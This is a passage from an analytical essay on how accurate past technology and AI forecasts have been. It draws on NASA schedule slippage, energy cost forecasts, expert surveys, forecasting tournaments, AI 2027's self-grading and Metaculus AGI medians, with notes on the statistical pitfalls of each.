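A project planned for five years would take almost nine on average if it started at level 4, and about six if it started at level 7. The averages roughly follow the formula

$$\text{average slippage} = 8.29\,e^{-0.56L},$$

where $L$ is the level, so each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The fit looks very good ($R^2 = 0.94$), but it is a fit to five averages of about six programmes each, and Dubos and colleagues themselves advise caution. At every level, including level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time.

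They turned each level into quantiles by assuming that slippage follows a bell curve, with the mean given by the formula and a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range between the best and worst programmes. For a level 6 project, this puts the 80% quantile at 1.43 times the planned duration. The bell curve is probably too narrow, because dividing by four suits a sample of about 30, but six draws typically span only about 2.5 standard deviations. Dividing by 2.5 instead would raise the 80% quantile from 1.43 to 1.51 times the plan at level 6, and from 2.32 to 2.58 times at level 4.

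The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and Dubos and colleagues quote its 2007 statement on satellites whose critical technologies are still at the early readiness levels, the stage of discovery and invention. GAO concluded that "there is no way to estimate how long it would take" to build them. It advised keeping technologies out of a programme until they reach level 6, and preferably level 7. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) attributes delays and cost increases to technologies that were less mature than recommended, and it says that an assessment describes a technology only at the time it is made. FedTech's *What Is Technology Readiness?* (2020) adds that even a good assessment doesn't eliminate the risk.

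Dubos and colleagues say their numbers add nuance to GAO's statement, and for level 4 they do. But discovery and invention sound more like levels 1 to 3, for which the study has no data. Extending its formula to level 2 gives an average slippage of 270%, but the 28 programmes provide no evidence for or against that figure. The data also can't be used to estimate the probability that a programme never finishes, because a cancelled programme has no final duration.

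Applying these figures to AGI seems like a misuse of them. If memory storage, the largest gap in Khoja's checklist, is at level 4, and we treat the 3.2 years from his forecast to his median as a plan, a slippage of 78% would move the median from the end of 2028 to mid-2031. But NASA's planned durations are commitments by people who want their programme approved, while Khoja is an outsider judging other people's work. In the experiments on everyday projects, outsiders tended to overestimate delays. He may also have allowed for delays already, since a median is supposed to include them.

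The widening spread is more relevant. If even teams with a budget and a design can't predict to within a factor of two or three when a level 4 technology will be ready, a forecaster should use a much wider distribution for memory storage than for the gaps where something already works. AGI also can't arrive until the last gap closes. Dubos and Saleh separately treat a spacecraft as a portfolio of technologies and study how the number of instruments and the mix of readiness levels affect delivery. An AGI checklist has the same structure when companies work on all the gaps in parallel.

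### Energy costs that fell faster than expected

Spacecraft tend to be late, but many energy technologies became cheap earlier than experts expected. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests forecasts from structured expert surveys and from statistical models against actual costs in 2019. The models used only the data available at some earlier date. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies covered as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell.

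The models used two simple laws. Under Wright's law, cost $c$ depends on cumulative production $x$, and under Moore's law it depends on time $t$:

$$c = a\,x^{-b} \qquad \text{or} \qquad c = a\,e^{-mt}.$$

Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage, $1 - 2^{-b}$, is the learning rate.

Each forecast gave a range from the 5% to the 95% quantile, so a calibrated method's ranges should contain about 90% of outcomes. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, some of the experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost, but the models' ranges were much more likely to. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, though each method's medians were above the actual cost for five of the six. The experts therefore tended to underestimate progress, and their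 ranges were too narrow to cover the error. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews often find this overconfidence, which also appears in laboratory experiments.

Five out of six is less convincing than it sounds. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, at least five of the six would still be in the same direction about 22% of the time. The errors also aren't independent. The list includes two kinds of wind power and two kinds of electrolysis, and Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. Todd's scored AI forecasts have the same problem.

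*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together predicted that battery packs would reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. It reports that the market reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. The climate researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. He also warned that prices could hit a floor, and a polysilicon shortage did push solar prices up in early 2021.

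The models have also succeeded beyond these six technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against later years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two give nearly the same forecasts when production grows exponentially. If $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, Wright's law gives a cost proportional to $e^{-bgt}$, which is Moore's law with $m = bg$. A trend over time can therefore work well for decades and then fail when production stops growing at the same rate. METR's time-horizon trend could fail in a similar way if the growth of computing power slows.

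Forecasters still have to choose a model. *The structure of technological learning* examines equipment that makes hydrogen from water and finds that defensible models give materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. The models might differ, for example, in whether they assume that experience in China lowers costs in Europe.

### The same wind survey, five years later

In 2015, 163 wind experts each gave a median estimate and an 80% interval for the future costs of wind power. The survey's median forecast was that costs would fall 24–30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind power.

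Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared experts' forecasts with actual costs five years later. Onshore costs had fallen by 28–36% between 2014 and 2019, and offshore costs by 28–49%, so the drop that experts expected by 2030 had largely happened about a decade early. Costs fell below the low estimates of the vast majority of experts, and only a small minority of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that virtually every forecast from that period was wrong.

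Part of this miss wasn't the experts' fault, because the survey's instructions were to ignore interest rates and the price of materials, and both fell. Wiser and colleagues estimate that this accounts for only about 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Competitive auctions and larger turbines probably mattered more. The experts had correctly named larger turbines as the most important way to cut costs, but they underestimated how fast turbines would grow. By 2019, turbines had achieved 44–48% of the growth expected by 2030, in 31% of the time. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a good list of gaps will produce good dates.

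Extending the past trend wouldn't have helped. Onshore wind costs had fallen by 10–20% for each doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 they fell by 35–46% per doubling. Offshore wind costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, so a trend line would have predicted further increases. The experts at least expected costs to start falling. Wiser and colleagues conclude that there's no reason to think surveys are less accurate than other methods for wind, which is somewhat at odds with the results of Meng and colleagues.

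For offshore wind, the experts whom the survey organisers had identified in advance as leaders tended to be more accurate than the others. For onshore wind, the better forecasters knew about whole systems rather than single components, and about several regions. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference. The more accurate experts were also more optimistic and left a wider gap between their low and median estimates. Optimism would look like skill in any period when costs fell unusually fast, so the wider ranges are probably the more useful lesson.

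Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. The 2015 survey had supplied a default value for current costs, which might have anchored the answers, so this time the experts had to give their own. They expected costs to fall 37–49% by 2050, about the same percentages as the earlier group. But they started from much lower costs, so their forecasts for 2050 were 43–54% below the 2015 forecasts. Their answers for onshore wind imply a learning rate of about 13%, close to the old historical rate and far below the recent one.

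So the experts as a group corrected the starting point but not the pace. They could be right, since a five-year burst may not last, and Wiser and colleagues say it's too early to judge forecasts that run to 2050. They may instead be repeating the same mistake from a lower baseline. A forecaster who raises the AGI Score for current systems but keeps the old rate of progress makes the same choice and should have a reason for it.

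Wind costs are a limited guide to forecasting AGI, a threshold that nobody has reached. Wind turbines already worked, and forecasters were estimating how fast their cost would keep falling. Some capability gaps are similar, such as spatial reasoning, where scores were already rising. Energy forecasts suggest that experts could easily underestimate how fast these gaps will close. Memory storage is different because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, so there was no rate of improvement to underestimate.

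Asking experts an easier question may avoid this problem. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised, rather than estimating costs. The analysts then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Direct estimates usually do much worse, although the researchers already knew the outcomes when they tested the method.

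Forecasters could use Khoja and Hiscott's three classes to estimate dates in a similar way if someone had recorded how long past advances in each class took. The record would need to include research problems that looked one breakthrough away but stayed unsolved, or the estimates would be too short.

### Old predictions that nobody can score

Cost forecasts are easy to check because they predict a number, which most old predictions about technology don't. To help Open Philanthropy decide how far it could rely on long-range forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) searched for forecasting exercises with horizons of at least ten years. He found it hard to learn much from them. Many predictions were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check others was hard to find. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline to compare with, so a good success rate might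 mean only that the questions were easy. Few studies could show what had made some forecasts better than others.

The available scores vary widely by subject. George Wise (1976) collected technology predictions that he could judge right or wrong and sorted them into 18 areas. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* gives his results, which range from 18% right for housing to 78% right in the best area. The housing figure represents four right out of 22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 40% for the underlying rate. Dividing a collection of forecasts by subject soon leaves samples too small to support strong conclusions.

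In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published what is probably the best-known list, with 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the predictions, and it found that fewer than half had come true in time. About 80% of those in computing and communications were right, compared with under half in every other field. The list correctly predicted pocket phones, but it also predicted artificial moons to light large areas at night. Some entries were vague enough to require judgment. For example, "some control" of the weather might or might not include seeding clouds to make rain.

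Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, so their calibration depends on what "very likely" means. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For probability $p$ and a share $r$ of events that happen, it is

$$B = r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)\,p^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If half the predictions came true, which is slightly generous, Kahn and Wiener would score 0.41 if "very likely" means 90% and 0.29 if it means 70%. Either way, they would have done better to say 50% every time. On the computing predictions alone, with 80% right, they would score 0.17 under either reading.

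Albright attributed the success of Kahn and Wiener's computer forecasts to steady, long-running improvements in cost and performance, which they could extrapolate. That success supports forecasting AI from measured trends more than forecasting when an unsolved problem will be solved. The 100 predictions are also far from 100 independent tests, because the same two people made them at the same time with the same expectations about the economy and government spending.

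### What predicts accuracy

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored published technology forecasts against what had happened and tested whether nine attributes affected accuracy. Only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though the reason was unclear from the data.

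Expert judgement did best on one measure, the share of forecast events that had happened, whether or not on time. Fye and colleagues suggest that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. If so, Khoja and Hiscott's view that no gap is likely to need a paradigm shift deserves more trust than the years 2028 and 2030. But experts might also have chosen safer events, because a prediction that some technology will eventually exist is easier to get right than one with a demanding specification.

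Carie Mullins, one of that study's researchers, later led a retrospective analysis of long-term forecasts for the consultancy now called BryceTech. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that method and time horizon also mattered more than most other attributes in BryceTech's work. The agreement is useful, but the findings are not independent because some of the same people and methods were involved in both.

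Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. By contrast, the NASA programmes were nearly always late, and the energy forecasts were mostly too pessimistic. A mixed collection of forecasts would naturally include both kinds of error. So the general claim that "technology forecasts are too optimistic" doesn't justify adding a standard correction of several years to an AGI date.

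Such comparisons are difficult when some of the predicted events haven't happened yet. Suppose ten forecasters each predict a different invention for 2000. Five of the inventions arrive in 1995, and the other five still don't exist. If an analyst compares dates only for the inventions that arrived, the forecasts look five years too pessimistic, even though half of them were at least 26 years too optimistic. To avoid this error, the analyst has to include the missing inventions and count each as late by at least the time since its predicted date.

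People's memories are even more selective. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, and there are still no fusion power stations. Writers repeat both stories because the predictions were so wrong. They would have much less reason to quote a 1901 prediction of flight within a few years, or a 1955 prediction that fusion would take a century. We therefore can't use collections of famous mistakes to tell how often experts are wrong, or in which direction.

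These examples do show that forecasts of things nobody has done before can be much too early or much too late, even when the forecaster works on the problem. If the date of AGI is too uncertain to predict, some of the probability has to go on the next few years. Wright's mistake illustrates the danger of concluding instead that AGI must be far off.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

Muehlhauser's complaints apply much less to a study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists gave probabilities that countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They then compared the probabilities with what had happened.

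Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also declined faster with the length of the forecast for borders, where specialists had no advantage in the short run. The researchers tested how much the result depended on particular events. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated it. The advantage is therefore not very secure, and it is based on few events because few countries acquired nuclear weapons in these decades.

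Even so, this is probably the most encouraging result for forecasts based on missing capabilities. A country that wants a bomb needs fissile material, a working design, a way to deliver it and a government willing to make the necessary sacrifices. Specialists can follow all of these, much as an AI researcher can follow progress on a list of gaps. But other countries had already built nuclear weapons, so everyone knew that the list was complete and that each step was possible. Nobody knows either of these things about a list for AGI. A physicist in 1935 who tried to list the missing steps to a bomb would have left out nuclear fission, which no one discovered until 1938.

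The difference between the two topics also suggests using experts' short-range accuracy on a topic to decide whose long-range dates to use for it. If specialists can't beat generalists on questions about the next few years, the study gives little reason to expect them to do so at 25 years. It would make sense to weight experts separately for each missing capability if next year's benchmark scores are the test questions in Cooke's method. An expert with no advantage on the memory questions would then get no extra weight on the date for memory storage, even if she had predicted everything else well.

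## How dated forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made.

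One explanation for why predictions cluster around twenty years away is that this is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. There is less evidence for a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

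They also looked at 15 predictions that had already failed, found much the same pattern of waiting times, and suggested that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A 1970 prediction that AI was twenty years away was wrong, but a 2010 prediction that it was 16 to 25 years away meant 2026–2035, a period that includes both of Khoja's dates.

### A misread spreadsheet

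The most striking claim in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper's public spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert, but it had one for whether the prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's deference to experts. That column split the predictions 62 to 33, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Because the paper had used this column to separate the two groups, several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both.

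Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. He thought every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

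AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the database, which has 65 predictions after removing duplicates and survey summaries. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show which group knows more, since people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it. Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts (2015) suggests that people who expect human-level AI within a decade are more concerned about it and so talk about it more, and that publishers probably prefer alarming claims.

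This selection also affects the field's reputation for wild early optimism. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that six public predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but that those in a larger early survey were not. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 and finds that people now commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions implied. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had learned from the earlier failures.

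The more useful part of Armstrong and Sotala's paper may be its theory. They argue that people can predict "grind", meaning work that mostly needs time and money, reasonably well, but can't predict insight. For example, nobody can say when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved since 1859. A forecast based on grind is therefore only as good as the argument that no new insight is needed. Khoja and Hiscott try to show this for every gap except memory storage. Armstrong and Sotala also note that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, which almost never happens with dates for AGI. Forecasters do get that feedback on short-range predictions of AI progress.

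### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had put on what AI systems went on to achieve:

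| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

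Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Since the experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, the AI experts' better forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field.

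The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, since many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

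Cooke's method would give more weight to experts who do well on short-range questions like these. In the tournament, though, accuracy on such questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks, so weighting by it would probably have changed the group's long-term estimates little. A better test comes in 2030, when further questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, while Khoja gives an 80% chance that AI will reach his own threshold by the end of that year.

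*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

A forecast from a model can be wrong in the same way, but the cause is easier to find. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast when companies would be able to afford enough computation to train a human-level AI. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of AI 2027, she came close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one. Her estimate came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, where progress was slower than at the frontier. She had said she was least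 certain about this input, and the error in it was enough to make the whole forecast inaccurate.

### How Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027

AI 2027 is the best-documented forecast that ran too fast. The scenario, published in April 2025, includes many dated numbers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 of them with what had happened by the end of that year. They expressed the results as a "pace", where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is

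$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario takes to reach the observed value}}{\text{time that reality took}}.$$

If a company's revenue doubles in six months in the scenario and in nine months in reality, the pace is 0.67.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
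| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario's biggest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% in a few months, but the score rose only to 74.5%. That is about 19% of the predicted pace, assuming the predicted rise was a straight line. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025.

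Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as forecast when measured against a typical run of the April 2025 model among those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was only 0.66 times as fast when measured against the curve that the forecasters showed readers, which contained an error. Progress therefore roughly matched the model but fell well behind the published graph.

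The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was poor for a different reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated how large this speed-up already was when they wrote the scenario. By the end of 2025, they thought it had only reached the level they had assumed for the start of the year. This counts as very slow progress in the calculation, although they believe the speed-up grew significantly during 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project called the grade arguably too harsh. Overestimating where a trend starts and overestimating how fast it rises both lower the calculated pace, but they have different implications for later dates.

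The headline figure of 65% also depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, and got 58–66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and they are more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much companies will have. That reason is sensible, but the same evidence supports any figure from about 60% to 85%.

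In August 2026, the group raised its assessment to 70–90%, partly because of new evidence such as the continued growth of AI companies' revenue. But it also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 that had turned out badly. Because the two assessments are based on somewhat different predictions, the rise doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated. The scenario's biggest error by then was about public attention to AI, which hadn't grown at all according to the survey the group used. The scenario also has China's government pooling the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there was no sign of this.

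Outsiders reached quite different verdicts during 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged that events were about one month behind the scenario, while *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found a delay in what AI agents could do. *AI 2027*, a wiki page about discussions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the early predictions mostly extended existing benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on AI greatly speeding up its own development. The accuracy of the early predictions is therefore weak evidence for the later ones. For the same reason, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 doesn't establish that the same rate will hold in 2027.

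### A checklist with a date on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) comes close to being a gap forecast made by a crowd. It asks for the date when a single AI system will meet four conditions, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists:

- It passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that the human is the AI.
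- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge about the world.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, working from images of the pages.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The system has to be "unified", so four specialised programs packaged together wouldn't qualify. Metaculus says the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

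The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025 when a betting market about the same event, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, opened. In the summer of 2025, the median was somewhere between May and November 2027, and by 26 July 2026 it had moved to 23 August 2028. The median therefore put weakly general AI about two years away in both summers, which looks like a shorter version of the old twenty-year pattern.

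But a median that moves later doesn't necessarily mean that progress has disappointed anyone. Each month without the event removes some of the early dates, and the probability on them has to go elsewhere. If $F$ is the old arrival distribution and the event hasn't happened by time $t$, the new median $m$ satisfies

$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(t)}{2}.$$

When the Metaculus median was 2 May 2027, the 25% quantile was 28 December 2025 and the 75% quantile was 9 May 2030. Interpolating between these dates gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. If forecasters had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by then, the new median should be where the old curve reaches 68%, halfway between 36% and 100%, which is around the middle of 2029. The actual median was most of a year earlier. The calculation is rough, partly because the forecasters weren't all the same people, but it suggests that they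 took the year's progress as evidence for an earlier arrival.

Forecasts for a harder Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, support this reading. The median moved from June 2033 in August 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026. Because the event was so far off, forecasters had put little probability on it happening between those dates, so good news could move the median earlier.

People also disagree about which of the four conditions is the hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. One trader in the betting market instead bet against arrival by the end of 2025 because of the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions, or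 when its developers state confidently and credibly that it can. AI companies have little commercial reason to test their best models on an old Atari game, so the resolution date could depend partly on whether any of them runs the test.

### Whether closing gaps reveals new ones

A list from 2020 that includes an Atari game seems dated now. This illustrates a general objection to gap forecasts, which is that each time AI closes the gaps on a list, people notice others nobody had thought to include. In 2019, critics of OpenAI's GPT-2 pointed to its lack of reasoning and common sense. Later models overcame many of those limits, and the critics shifted their attention to memory and long projects.

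The objection matters most to someone who uses a checklist to forecast AI that can do people's work, rather than a score on the list itself. Suppose closing each gap reveals $r$ new ones on average, all equally large. A list of $n$ gaps then leads to an expected total of

$$n + nr + nr^2 + \cdots = \frac{n}{1-r}.$$

Seven listed gaps become an expected total of 10 if $r$ is 0.3 and 14 if it is 0.5. If the gaps close in sequence, an $r$ of 0.5 doubles the expected time. If $r$ is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Nobody knows what $r$ is for AI, and a forecaster who only adds up the listed gaps assumes it is zero.

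Recent benchmarks have revealed new gaps in AI capabilities, but these gaps have also closed very quickly. Reasoning puzzles looked like a clear weakness in 2025, when GPT-5 scored under 20% on ARC-AGI-2. On the next version, ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the standard set-up rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the set was released in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

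These results can't be used to estimate $r$, because benchmark designers search for tasks that current models fail. As long as any such tasks exist, someone will build a test around them, and the first scores will be close to zero. We'd therefore expect a steady supply of new tests whether many important gaps remain or only a few odd ones. How quickly the scores rise is more informative. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the test didn't reveal an obstacle that needed years of work, at least for games of that kind.

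One partly correct reply to the objection is that newer lists are closer to real work, so each leaves fewer gaps for people to discover afterwards. The Metaculus list includes a game and an exam, while Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 list leads up to coding on an AI company's own projects. An AI that closed all the gaps on their list would almost certainly be useful to programmers. But ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath are difficult without resembling most people's jobs.

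Experience with coding tools also partly supports the objection. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. If tools that score well on coding tests can slow down experienced programmers, the tests must have omitted some obstacles. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up, but they were estimating their own productivity and worked in a different setting. The two results and the methods behind them differ too much to tell how many of those obstacles later models have removed.

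### Early on tests, late in practice

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but forecasts for 2025 mostly overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much as they did. A forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence recorded her answers to the survey in December 2024, and she too was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom, which is that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on benchmarks and overestimate how soon it will be useful.

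The change probably reflects when people made their forecasts more than any lasting bias. Participants in the 2022 tournament finished before ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen two years of surprisingly fast progress and raised their expectations, in some cases by slightly too much. Correcting the 2025 benchmark forecasts for the errors of 2022 would have made many of them worse.

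The timing also varies between practical effects. Revenue came early, while the effect on the speed of AI research came later than AI 2027 assumed. AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI assistants for everyday tasks would struggle to find users in 2025, while coding agents would become valuable. Customers can pay a lot for a tool well before it speeds up research much, so "practical effects come late" is too broad to be a useful rule.

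Other graded forecasts add little evidence. The State of AI Report, whose "AGI 2027" prediction Lee criticised, graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts had no stated probabilities, so the 48% success rate could reflect poor judgement or a preference for bold predictions. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track, one (that open-source models would fade) was clearly wrong, and four couldn't be graded yet.

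These results provide very few independent tests. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament all came from the same wave of progress in language models. Even if they were independent, four errors in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The SWE-bench misses in the survey and in AI 2027 concern the same benchmark in the same year. None of the scored AI forecasts looked more than about three years ahead, so they can't show how accurate forecasts are five or ten years ahead.

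Few of these forecasts concern a missing ability rather than a score that was already rising. The closest to Khoja's memory gap is the Olympiad gold medal, which AI won even though participants had thought it very unlikely so soon. That is a good reason not to dismiss an early breakthrough in memory. But it is only one case, and a computer can check answers in mathematics, which makes it easier to train a model on than remembering what a user wanted last week.

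## Correcting and updating a dated forecast

Some past forecasts of AI progress were too early and others too late, so nobody can correct Khoja's dates by adding or subtracting a standard number of years. If a forecaster has a long record of scored forecasts, though, an analyst can rescale her new probabilities to fit that record, which statisticians call recalibration.

### Recalibrating one person's probabilities

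The usual method works on the log odds, $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, which are 0 for a probability of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and −1.39 for 20%. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write the corrected probability $\tilde{p}$ as

$$\ln\frac{\tilde{p}}{1-\tilde{p}} = \gamma \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\delta.$$

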